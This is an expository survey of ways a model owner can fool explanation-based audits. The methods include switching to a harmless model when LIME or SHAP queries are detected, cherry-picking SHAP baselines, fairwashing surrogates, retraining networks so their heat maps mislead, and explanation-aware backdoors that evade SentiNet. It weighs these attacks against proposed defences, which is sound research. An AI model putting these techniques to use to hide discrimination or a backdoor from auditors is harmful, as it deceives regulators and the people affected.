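A company under audit controls its model even when the auditor picks the test inputs. Suppose a bank wants approval for a program that scores loan applications. The program stays on the bank's servers, and the auditor can send it any application and read the score. Without the weights, the auditor can't compute gradients or look at activations, but can still use LIME and SHAP, which need only the model's outputs. If both assign low importance to race and gender, the auditor may conclude that the program doesn't use them.

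Both methods query the model with made-up applications, so a bank that can tell these from real ones can answer them differently.

### A different model for the auditor

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this with a biased model $f$, a harmless model $\psi$, and a detector that separates real records from artificial ones. The company deploys the combination

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector takes } x \text{ for a real record,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

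Real applicants get the biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive answers from the harmless model.

To train the detector, the researchers took real records and made artificial copies the way the explanation method would. For LIME, they added random noise to every value. These copies are easy to spot because a column that should contain only 0 or 1 now contains numbers like 0.37. For SHAP, they replaced randomly chosen values with values from ten typical profiles. These copies are harder to spot because each value may be plausible on its own. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell copies from originals.

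The experiments used three data sets. COMPAS describes 6,172 defendants in Florida and their risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and the task is to predict whether violent crime is above the median. German Credit has about 1,000 loan applicants. The biased models for COMPAS and Communities and Crime used only race, and the one for German Credit used only gender. The harmless models for the two crime data sets relied on decoys, which were one or two invented columns unrelated to race. For German Credit, the decoy was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

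The table shows how often race or gender no longer ranked first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased model on real records.

| Data set | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decision as biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
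| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

Race and gender still appeared among LIME's top three features. With one decoy, they ranked second or third about as often as any other feature, so an auditor would have had no reason to single them out. With two decoys, the decoys took the top two places in nearly every case. The decoys worked less well against SHAP, which still ranked race first for 33% of defendants when two were used. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which claims that neither method flagged race or gender as important for any test case.

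A small calculation shows how the switch works. Suppose the detector catches 90% of artificial records, whatever they contain, and never mistakes a real one. Let $r$ be 1 for applicants of one race and 0 for everyone else, and let the decoy $h$ also be 0 or 1. The biased model outputs $r$ and the harmless model outputs $h$, so the average answer to an artificial record is

$$0.1\,r + 0.9\,h .$$

A linear fit like LIME's therefore gives race a weight of about 0.1 and the decoy about 0.9, though every real decision depends on race alone.

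SHAP is harder to fool because its scores must add up to the difference between the applicant's actual output and the average. For example, suppose a real applicant has $r = 1$ and $h = 0$, and both features average 0.5 in a baseline sample of real people. The model's output is 1, but the formula for artificial records gives only 0.1. The other 0.9 is added when SHAP fills in the applicant's last feature, which makes the record real again. Each of the $d$ features is equally likely to come last, so each gets an extra $0.9/d$. With ten features, race gets $0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14$, the decoy gets $-0.45 + 0.09 = -0.36$, and each of the eight irrelevant features gets 0.09. The decoy still has the largest score in magnitude, but race is less well hidden than in the linear fit. Slack and colleagues attribute their weaker results on SHAP to this requirement that the scores add up.

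Hiding discrimination this way requires a fairly good detector. The researchers rated detectors by their F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that catches every artificial record and raises no false alarms. LIME kept ranking race first until the F1 score reached about 0.8, and then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. Changing LIME's settings or the number of profiles in SHAP's baseline did not help the auditor. However, a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so it makes sense to run both.

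To fool SHAP, the owner also had to give up some of the discrimination. When the detector misclassifies a real record as artificial, the harmless model makes the decision. If that model gives each of the two possible answers equally often, and independently of race, it matches the biased model's decision half the time. The 25% of decisions that changed in Communities and Crime would then imply that the detector misclassified about half of the real communities.

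Slack and colleagues made their biased models as extreme as possible. Their COMPAS model labels all African-American defendants, and only them, high-risk. Hiding such extreme bias is impressive, but anyone with a list of real decisions and the defendants' race would see it without LIME or SHAP. A company with a less extreme model could admit that outcomes differ by race and blame legitimate differences between the groups.

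### Choosing whom to compare

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a dispute between an auditor and a company. In a hiring version, the auditor has found that the company's model gives women lower scores than men on average, and the company replies that the model doesn't use sex. If the job involves carrying heavy objects, a model that uses only height and muscle mass will still favour men, and the company could defend those criteria.

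To settle the matter, the auditor divides the gap among the features. For each pair of a woman $x$ and a man $z$, SHAP explains the difference between their scores, with $z$ as the baseline. Let $\Phi_i$ be the average score of feature $i$ over all pairs. Then

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = E\big[f(x) \mid \text{women}\big] - E\big[f(z) \mid \text{men}\big],$$

so the features' scores add up to the whole gap. A large negative score for sex would show that the model uses sex directly, and the company could not deploy it.

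Going through every pair takes too long, and the company doesn't want to hand over everyone's data, so the two sides agree that the company will supply a sample from each group (200 people per sample in the main experiments). The company hasn't tampered with the model, and the auditor can run the standard SHAP software on these samples and get exactly the figures that the company reported.

The company picks the women at random but chooses the men with care. It gives man $j$ a chance $\omega_j$ of selection and looks for the weights that minimise

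$$\beta \sum_j \omega_j\, \phi_s(z_j) + \lambda\, W(\omega).$$

Here $\phi_s(z_j)$ is the score for sex when man $j$ is the baseline, and $\beta$ is the sign of the honest score ($+1$ or $-1$), so the minimisation pushes the score for sex towards zero. $W$ measures how far the model outputs of the selected men differ from those of all men. The company tries many values of $\lambda$ and runs the auditor's own statistical tests on the results. It keeps the strongest manipulation that these tests flag less than 10% of the time, compared with up to 5% for honest samples.

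Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 attacks on four data sets to hide models' reliance on race, gender or age. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's score by about 90% on COMPAS and a Portuguese bank's marketing data, and by about 50% on the census income and Communities and Crime data sets. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

The attack works only if sex affects some people's scores more than others', as it easily can in the neural networks and tree ensembles that the researchers tested. If a model adds a fixed amount to every man's score, each man in the sample yields the same SHAP score for sex, so choosing among them achieves nothing. The method also hides only one feature at a time, apart from a preliminary extension, and the researchers did not test it on the version of SHAP that conditions on known values.

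A stricter auditor in this scenario could also prevent the company from choosing which records to share. The company begins by handing over the model's outputs for everyone in the data, so the auditor could pick rows from that list at random and ask for those people's records. If the company altered a record to compensate, the model's output for it might no longer match the list.

A similar trick works on partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one, a program sets the feature to the same value for everyone in a data set, averages the predictions, and repeats this for the next value. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack by Baniecki and others that poisons this data. A genetic algorithm makes many small changes to the data and keeps those that move the curve in the desired direction. In their example, a model predicts heart attacks,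 and the attacker changes three columns but not the one for sex. The plot can then hide the effect of sex or make it look suspicious. If sex mattered only in patients with high blood pressure, for instance, lowering everyone's blood pressure in the data would flatten the curve.

Genetic algorithms can produce unrealistic data. When Laberge and colleagues tried an earlier genetic-algorithm attack on SHAP, their tests repeatedly detected it. Like SHAP, ordinary fairness statistics can be manipulated because they depend on which people are in the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) credits Fukuchi and colleagues with showing that a company can select a sample that looks fair and still resembles the full data.

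### Picking the most convenient explanation

A company may also offer the auditor a simple model, called a surrogate, as a summary of its complicated one. The surrogate might be a short list of rules that reproduces most of the original's decisions. Many different lists can do this about equally well, so the company can choose which one to show. Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the word "fairwashing" in 2019 for exploiting this choice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises fairwashing as building a surrogate whose predictions stay close to the unfair model's but whose explanations look fair.

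This is possible because features are correlated. If income differs between racial groups, a rule about income can reproduce many decisions that the model based on race. Researchers call such a surrogate high-fidelity because its predictions agree with the model's, even though it isn't faithful to how the model makes its decisions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how people react to such summaries, using rules for a model that helps to decide on bail. Baniecki and Biecek report that different high-fidelity explanations of the same model considerably changed people's judgement. Trust fell when the rules included race or gender and rose when they mentioned features relevant to bail. It is reasonable to object to the use of race, but the company decides whether people see it in the rules. In another study that Baniecki and Biecek describe, Schneider and colleagues asked 140 online participants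 to judge whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and collected 3,500 answers. Manipulated explanations deceived many of the participants.

An auditor can look for a misleading surrogate by checking how often it agrees with the model in each group. Suppose it agrees on 98% of 900 majority applicants and 70% of 100 minority applicants. Overall agreement is $(882 + 70)/1000 = 95.2\%$, which hides the surrogate's poor agreement on minority applicants, where discrimination would show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that an honest but imperfect surrogate will also agree with the model more often for some groups than others, and that no method can rule out fairwashing in general.

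The same problem affects counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. There are usually several such changes, so the company can truthfully report one that leaves out the sensitive feature.

Customers who receive explanations one at a time have even less evidence than an auditor. Le Merrer and Trédan studied a service that makes biased decisions but explains them using a surrogate model that looks fair. According to Baniecki and Biecek, they found that a user would need an impractically large number of queries to detect the deception.

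### Defences against the switch

Most defences try to make the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate harder to distinguish from real ones. In the calculation with the 90% detector, the weight of race equals the share of artificial records that the detector misses. If the auditor made the records so realistic that the detector caught only 30% of them, race would get a weight of 0.7 and the decoy 0.3.

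Ghalebikesabi and colleagues changed SHAP to take its replacement values from records close to the one being explained. Baniecki and Biecek report that this protected SHAP against the switch. They mention related defences that restrict LIME to permitted values or use a program to generate more realistic records.

Realistic sampling requires the program to learn which combinations of values actually occur, and this can be harder than the original prediction task. Realistic samples also tend to preserve correlations, so the explanation can't separate race from postcode if they nearly always go together, just as SHAP couldn't separate the hospital tag from the lesion.

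Carmichael and Scheirer leave the explanation method unchanged and filter its artificial records. Their program gives each record an abnormality score by comparing it with its nearest neighbours among real records that received the same label. If the model answers unusual records in a suspicious way, the scores are distributed differently from those of real data, which reveals the attack. The program can then discard the most abnormal records before computing the explanation. In an example on Communities and Crime, this brought race back to the top of a SHAP explanation, although Baniecki and Biecek describe the recovery as partial. The result depends on a threshold the auditor chooses. The model still gives a harmless answer to any record that passes the auditor's filter but that the company's detector recognises as artificial, so the outcome depends on which of the two is better at detecting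 such records.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combine LIME and SHAP by multiplying the two scores for each feature. They first repeated Slack and colleagues' COMPAS attack and got nearly the same results. The combined method scored above 0.8 on their measure of explanation accuracy until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and its accuracy then declined more gradually than LIME's.

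The multiplication is hard to justify, though. Chauhan and colleagues treat SHAP scores as numbers between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, like the −0.4 for the missing hospital tag, and the product of two negative scores is positive. If the attack drives LIME's score for race to zero, as in one example from Slack and colleagues, the product is zero whatever the SHAP score is. Chauhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they used detectors built for LIME or SHAP alone. A company that knew about the combination would build a detector for both methods.

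Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid artificial records altogether. Their method needs only a table of real cases and the model's decisions, and asks how much each value helps to predict the decision. It fits

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(G + \sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j)\Big) \quad \text{for every set } J \text{ of features},$$

where $C(x)$ is the model's decision, $G$ is the guess without any information, $f_j(x_j)$ is the contribution of knowing feature $j$, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability. The program hides random features during training, so that each contribution has to be useful even when others are missing. Because it never sends the model a new input, it can't trigger the switch.

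Rawal and colleagues tested the method on models with the switch, running ten experiments on criminal justice and lending data. It ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them. LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5% of cases, with one exception.

The method clearly succeeds against the attack that Slack and colleagues designed, but the test suits it very well. In the original attack, race or gender alone determines the biased model's decision, which makes that feature as easy as possible to find by looking for good predictors. A simple table of outcomes by race would reveal the bias about as well.

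A feature can also predict a model's decisions without the model using it. In the hiring example, a model that considers only height and muscle mass would still favour men, so knowing an applicant's sex would help to predict its decision whenever height and muscle mass were hidden. The method would give sex some of the credit, and the company could fairly object that the model never used it. Rawal and colleagues present the method's ability to score features the model never receives as an advantage, but it is a drawback for an auditor trying to separate direct use of race from correlation with race.

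Rawal and colleagues' audit of Amazon's product rankings shows where the method is more useful. Outsiders can't query that system freely, so auditors usually train a substitute on published listings and explain the substitute. Rawal and colleagues trained five substitutes with accuracies between 69% and 72%, and found that the features SHAP identified as important depended on which substitute they explained. Amazon could dismiss any of these explanations as a product of the substitute. Their own method, which works directly from the listings, gave high scores to two features: whether a product is one of Amazon's own brands and whether Amazon sells it. The substitutes had not revealed the second pattern. Nobody outside the company can check whether the ranking system uses either feature.

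### Explanations as evidence in a dispute

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that better defences will not solve the underlying problem. The paper distinguishes cooperative contexts, such as debugging, where everyone wants the explanation to be informative, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient want different things. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial context, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal.

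Bordt and colleagues start their argument from the purpose of explanations under the law, which is to help people decide whether to trust a system, contest a decision, or do better next time. A false explanation is useless for all of these. But a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. Explanation methods can report which features contributed or which changes would alter the result, but every way of calculating this involves choices. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction about one person's income, SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth.

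This ambiguity is a nuisance when the parties cooperate, but in a dispute it lets the provider choose among explanations. A bank can select the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, and it also influences the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. It can try several legitimate methods and present the result that suits it, without having to design an attack on any particular one.

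The recipient also can't easily test the explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that outsiders can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. Outsiders with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. The paper calls post hoc explanations "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial contexts and concludes that a society unwilling to leave any discretion to the owner of a black box should require a model that people can read.

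The company has less of this discretion if the auditor computes the explanation, because the auditor then picks the method and its settings and can insist on a random sample of real records. But the company still controls the model, and the switch shows that this can be enough to hide discrimination. The company could also retrain a network to produce misleading explanations.

Another answer, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, is to give people counterfactuals, which they can use to understand, contest or change a decision. Unlike a list of scores, a counterfactual can be checked by someone with query access. If the bank says a higher income would have changed its decision, they can resubmit the application with that income. This addresses the objection that the explanation may be false, but the bank can still choose a true one that leaves out race.

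Testing decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, also has limits. A gap in decisions between racial groups doesn't show whether the model uses race, and an applicant who has only their own refusal can't compare groups. An auditor with query access can do better by changing only the race on real applications and checking whether the decisions change. If the company's detector classifies most of the edited applications as real, the biased model will answer them. This test needs no explanation method, which supports Bordt and colleagues' recommendation.

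They found that the General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions but creates no general right to an explanation, and that the draft AI Act did not clearly create one either. Article 86 of the final Act entitles some people to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have relied on a listed high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, and must have significantly affected the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

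The deployer, such as the bank, has to provide this explanation, an arrangement Bordt and colleagues warned about. Regulators may not always be able to check it with queries. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 of the Act as giving regulators access to test data and the model's outputs, but not always the ability to run the model on new inputs. Under that reading, a regulator might be unable to use LIME or SHAP, or to resubmit an application with a different race, and would have to work from records the company supplied.

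## Can a network be trained so that its explanations mislead?

A company can train a network for a particular explanation as well as for accuracy, even if an auditor will later have the weights and can run any explanation method on any input. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) describe a hypothetical lazy developer who discovers that an income-prediction model relies on race. Instead of fixing the model, he retrains it until the explanations no longer show the problem. The regulator then sees good accuracy and harmless explanations, but has no copy of the original model for comparison.

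This was tested on census income data. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave race and sex high scores before retraining but not afterward, while accuracy stayed essentially the same.

### Adding the heat map to the training loss

Most of their experiments used three image networks that others had already trained on ImageNet. Heo and colleagues continued the training with an extra term in the loss:

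$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \phi(x_i) - m \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second compares the heat map $\phi(x_i)$ of each training picture with a map $m$ chosen in advance, such as a bright frame around the border. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Other versions of the second term lower the scores of the pixels that used to rank highest, or move the centre of the heat map away from its original position.

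The table shows results for Grad-CAM. Success is the percentage of 10,000 validation pictures whose heat map changed as intended, judged by the researchers' own thresholds. Accuracy is the percentage of validation pictures for which the network's first choice is correct.

| Manipulation | VGG19: success, accuracy | ResNet50: success, accuracy | DenseNet121: success, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 72.4 | –, 76.1 | –, 74.4 |
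| Highlight the border | 89.2, 71.5 | 97.3, 74.2 | 81.8, 73.7 |
| Lower the top pixels | 96.0, 72.1 | 99.9, 74.7 | 98.3, 73.1 |
| Move the centre | 81.0, 70.6 | 67.3, 74.7 | 72.7, 72.4 |

An attacker who changes the network has to do so only once to alter its heat maps, even for new pictures, whereas an attack on the input has to be computed separately for each picture.

Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the explanations of two classes, so that in a picture containing both an elephant and a fire engine, the heat map for "elephant" would highlight the fire engine. With relevance propagation, the swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19 but almost never for DenseNet121.

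If the retraining had changed what the network relies on, the new heat maps would be correct. The researchers checked for such a change in one manipulated DenseNet121. They damaged pictures step by step, starting with the parts that a heat map ranked highest, and recorded how fast the class score fell. When they followed the original network's heat maps, the scores of the original and manipulated networks fell almost identically, so both were using much the same parts of the picture. When they followed the manipulated heat maps, the score fell more slowly than when they damaged parts at random.

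This result also weakens their claim that a regulator cannot detect the manipulation without the original model. A regulator needs only the network under audit to compare a heat map with a random order, and on this network the comparison would have given reason to suspect manipulation.

Checking with a second explanation method sometimes helps as well. The ResNet50 trained to highlight the border in Grad-CAM fooled relevance propagation on only 0.8% of pictures. But networks trained to fool relevance propagation often fooled Grad-CAM too. SmoothGrad was harder to fool than a single gradient. To get a convincingly false SmoothGrad map from VGG19, the researchers had to give up about 10% of its top-five accuracy, the share of pictures whose true class is among the network's first five choices.

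### Making a sensitive feature look unimportant

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, applied the idea to tables of people. They retrained small networks with a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to one sensitive feature $j$:

$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}} \right| .$$

Although the penalty involves only a gradient, it lowered the feature's rank under all six explanation methods tested, including integrated gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP. On the census data, for example, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people before the retraining and about 29 after it. For SHAP, the number fell from about 3,800 to almost none. The effect also held for people who were not in the training data.

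The paper describes the loss of accuracy as small. Across four data sets, average test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, and the modified networks changed 7 to 19% of the test predictions. The 19% was for defendants in the COMPAS data set, which is a lot if the aim is to change only the model's explanations.

It is also unclear how much discrimination the modified networks were hiding. A small gradient doesn't show that a feature has no effect, as a one-feature model makes plain. Let $x$ be 0 for women and 1 for men, and let

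$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3 .$$

The output is 0 for every woman (x = 0) and 1 for every man (x = 1), which is as discriminatory as a model can be. But the slope of the output is $6x(1 - x)$, which is 0 at both values of x, so the gradient gives gender no importance for anyone. The slope is positive only when x is between 0 and 1, and no one has a value in that range.

Integrated gradients would still reveal the effect of gender here. With a baseline of 0, it gives a man's gender the full score of 1, and SHAP would also give gender a nonzero score. In the experiments, however, gender dropped in these methods' rankings too. So the retraining probably did more than flatten the slope at the data points, and either made gender matter less or made other features matter more.

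Dimanov and colleagues argue that the modified networks still used the sensitive feature, because they were more accurate than networks trained with that feature held constant. But the researchers found no consistent pattern across six standard measures of fairness, and some of the modified networks were fairer than the originals. The results are good evidence that a low importance score doesn't show that a model is fair, but weaker evidence that the retraining hides discrimination without removing it.

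### Slopes that the data never test

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why there is so much room for this kind of manipulation. Real data fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. For example, almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like static rather than a photograph. Training and testing determine how a model behaves on real data, but a gradient also includes how the output would change if an input moved in directions that real data never take, which training and testing do not determine.

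Two features are enough to show this. Suppose that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, and consider the models

$$f_c(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1),$$

one for each number $c$. The bracket is 0 for every real case, so all of these models give the same output on all data. The gradient is $(1 - c,\; c)$, and the owner can choose $c$ freely.

| $c$ | Gradient | Output at (1, 1), a real case | Output at (1, 0), not a real case |
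|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | (4, −3) | 1 | 4 |

If $x_1$ is the sensitive feature, the owner would choose $c = 1$. The gradient would then attribute the output entirely to $x_2$, and no test on real data could reveal the change.

Each gradient in the table is accurate for its own model. With $c = 1$, the formula uses only $x_2$, as entering $(1, 0)$ confirms. Concluding from this that the decisions don't depend on $x_1$ is misleading, because every decision is the same as before.

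Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Let the input have $D$ features, and suppose that the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ with only $d$ dimensions. For any model $g$ and any target explanation $\phi^t$, there is another model $\tilde g$ with

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(\phi_i(x) - \phi^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ in } S,$$

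where $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of $\tilde g$, and both it and the target are scaled so that no score exceeds 0.5 in size. The proof describes positions by $d$ coordinates that run along the surface and $D - d$ that lead away from it. The values of $g$ on the data fix the slopes along the surface. The other slopes are free, and the proof sets them to match the target exactly. Only the $d$ fixed slopes can then be wrong, each by at most 1, and averaging over $D$ features gives $d/D$. The researchers prove similar results for gradient × input and for one form of relevance propagation.

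A colour picture from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values. If such pictures varied in only 30 independent ways, a number picked for illustration, the limit would be about 0.01. Whether that is strict depends on the target map. If the target gives 1% of the pixels a score of 0.5 and the rest 0, a blank map differs from it by only $0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$, well within the limit. For a sparse target like this, meeting the limit does not guarantee a convincing forgery. The theorem also proves only that a suitable function exists, not that ordinary training will find it.

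Experiments suggest that a network can often be trained to give misleading explanations. Anders and colleagues trained networks on three datasets of small images to match an original network's outputs while producing heat maps shaped like the number 42. The structural similarity between the new maps and the target was around 0.8, where 1 means identical, including on test images. Classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced misleading heat maps under all three methods of gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

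### The bank that adds a tax column

Anders and colleagues also give an example that needs no neural network. A bank scores applicants as $0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Any attribution would show the problem. The bank then adds a column for taxes paid, which in this example are always 40% of income, and changes the score to

$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income} + 1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}).$$

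The last bracket is always 0, so no applicant's score changes. But for a man with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, gradient × input now assigns 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. On a bar chart, the bar for gender would be too small to see beside the other two.

The researchers acknowledge that this disguise is crude. An auditor might wonder why two enormous scores nearly cancel out, and anyone who changed the gender on an application would see the score move by 1.8. That test works because the data include both men and women with the same income. The result would be harder to interpret if the sensitive feature were tied to another column, as $x_1$ is to $x_2$, because changing one without the other would create a case that never occurs.

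### Projecting explanations onto the data

The remedy that Anders and colleagues propose follows from the theorem. Since an owner can freely set only the slopes that lead away from the data, the auditor should discard them and keep the part of the gradient that runs along the data. In the two-feature case, the data lie on the line through $(1, 1)$, and projecting the gradient onto that line gives

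$$\frac{(1 - c) + c}{2}\,(1, 1) = (0.5,\; 0.5)$$

for every $c$. The manipulation has disappeared.

To apply this to pictures, the auditor must estimate which directions the data take. For two simple collections, the researchers fitted a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 pictures were too far apart for that, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, and derived the directions from it. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They say that doing the same for ImageNet would be difficult and take a lot of computation. After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked similar, and training networks specifically to manipulate the projected maps was much less successful.

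The computing time may be a smaller drawback than the loss of information. The projected score is $(0.5, 0.5)$ whether the model uses only $x_1$, only $x_2$ or both. Like SHAP when it conditions on known values, the score can't show whether the model relies on the lesion or the hospital tag if the two always occur together.

Projection could also remove evidence of a backdoor. A trigger never appears in clean data, so adding one moves a picture in a direction that the data never take, and the projection deletes such directions. The method protects against misleading explanations of how the model treats ordinary inputs by ignoring how the model treats unusual ones.

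### Explanations that change when a trigger appears

The networks described so far give misleading explanations for every input. To avoid attention, an attacker could limit the deception to inputs that carry a trigger. Noppel and colleagues trained image networks to do this, using a small square as the trigger. They also trained the networks to keep the right predictions and the original heat maps on clean pictures. Their experiments cover three aims: forcing a chosen explanation, drawing attention away from a changed prediction, and making a changed prediction look normal.

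The table gives the range of results on CIFAR-10 for gradient maps, Grad-CAM and a method based on relevance propagation. The original network was 91.9% accurate.

| Aim | Prediction with trigger | Heat map with trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced explanation | Unchanged | A shape the attacker chose | 90.9–91.8% | 81.6–89.3% still correct |
| Misleading explanation | Attacker's class | Points elsewhere | 91.0–92.0% | 99.6–100% changed |
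| Normal-looking explanation | Attacker's class | As if there were no trigger | 90.9–91.9% | 99.8–100% changed |

Gradient maps were the hardest to control. They consist of scattered specks, so it is difficult to make them highlight a large area. Even on clean pictures, they differed more from the original network's maps than the other types of map did.

An attacker's best aim depends on the application. A normal-looking explanation would not help someone hide malware, because it would still list the program's suspicious features. Noppel and colleagues therefore tested misleading explanations on a malware detector. When the trigger was present, the detector classified essentially all malware as harmless, and the top ten features in the explanation were almost always typical of harmless programs.

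The case where the heat map looks normal matters most for detecting backdoors. If the heat map doesn't highlight the trigger, SentiNet pastes the wrong region onto its test pictures. A classifier using SentiNet's measurements could tell triggered from clean pictures at least 97% of the time for ordinary backdoors, but at most 66.4% for backdoors that keep the heat map looking normal (guessing would give 50%). The published version of the work, *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), reports that Februus, which removes the suspected trigger before classification, fails in the same way.

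So a normal heat map is not evidence that an input is free of triggers if a stranger trained the network. SentiNet's test would still work if it had the trigger, since pasting the trigger onto other pictures would still change their predictions, but the forged heat map keeps SentiNet from finding it. Trigger reconstruction looks for any small pattern that sends many pictures to the same class. It doesn't use a heat map, so forging the map shouldn't protect a backdoor from it.

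This kind of training can also manipulate explanations from methods that only query the model, as Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) showed in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*.

### Which countermeasures have been tested?

Noppel and colleagues found that a network trained to fool one explanation method generally did not fool the others, apart from a mild overlap between Grad-CAM and the propagation method. They suggest comparing several methods and looking for a consensus, but note that an attacker could include several methods in the training loss. They left both ideas to later work. Anders and colleagues fooled three gradient-based methods with a single network, which is a reason not to expect too much from a consensus of similar methods.

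Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, tested a defence that requires no retraining. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the activations $z$ in a standard range:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \gamma \cdot \frac{z - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta .$$

The average $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ are stored from training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked networks with their clean versions and concluded that the batch normalisation layers store part of the attack. They therefore discard all four stored quantities when the network is used, and normalise each channel with the average and variance of the current batch of pictures.

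On CIFAR-10, this worked very well against the misleading backdoor for Grad-CAM and the propagation method. The share of triggered pictures assigned to the attacker's class fell from 100% to about 1%, accuracy on them rose from 10% to about 85%, and the heat maps became much closer to those of a clean network. Results for gradient maps were worse. In one traffic-sign experiment with a backdoor that kept the gradient map looking normal, 57% of triggered pictures were still assigned to the attacker's class, and accuracy on them was 25%. Kadir and colleagues blame the instability of gradient maps, but that can't be the whole reason here, because the predictions were wrong too.

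The defence has nothing to replace in a network without batch normalisation, and the attacks succeeded on such networks. An attacker who expects the defence could also leave $\gamma$ and $\beta$ unchanged. When training could not change them, the backdoors still changed the prediction for 86 to 100% of triggered pictures. Kadir and colleagues reply that keeping them fixed may lower the network's accuracy on clean data. The defence is useful against existing attacks, but I wouldn't rely on it against an attacker who knows about it.

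All three kinds of backdoor still worked when the networks were trained with softplus units, which had helped against manipulated inputs. This is not surprising, because smoothing only limits how quickly the gradient can change between neighbouring inputs. Someone who controls the training can still build a smooth function with whatever gradient they like.

For text, the guarantee that Wang and Jia proved for their voting classifier offers some protection against dishonest training. The guarantee assumes nothing about how the underlying classifier behaves, so it should hold even if an attacker trained that classifier, as long as the auditor runs the voting.

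### Feature visualisations, concepts and counterfactuals

Feature visualisation is especially vulnerable to manipulation because it works entirely with artificial images. The search usually starts from random noise, so most of the images it passes through are unlike any photograph. For example, suppose each picture had a single pixel, whose value was between 0 and 1 in every photograph, and the search started at 5. The network's owner could give the unit's response a peak at 6, and the search would climb it regardless of how the unit responds to real photographs.

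Geirhos and colleagues built networks along these lines in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023). The networks' visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the units responded to natural images. Bareeva and colleagues got a similar effect in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) by retraining a network without adding parts to it. An auditor can guard against this by also looking at the real photographs that activate a unit most, although these won't reveal a trigger that no photograph contains.

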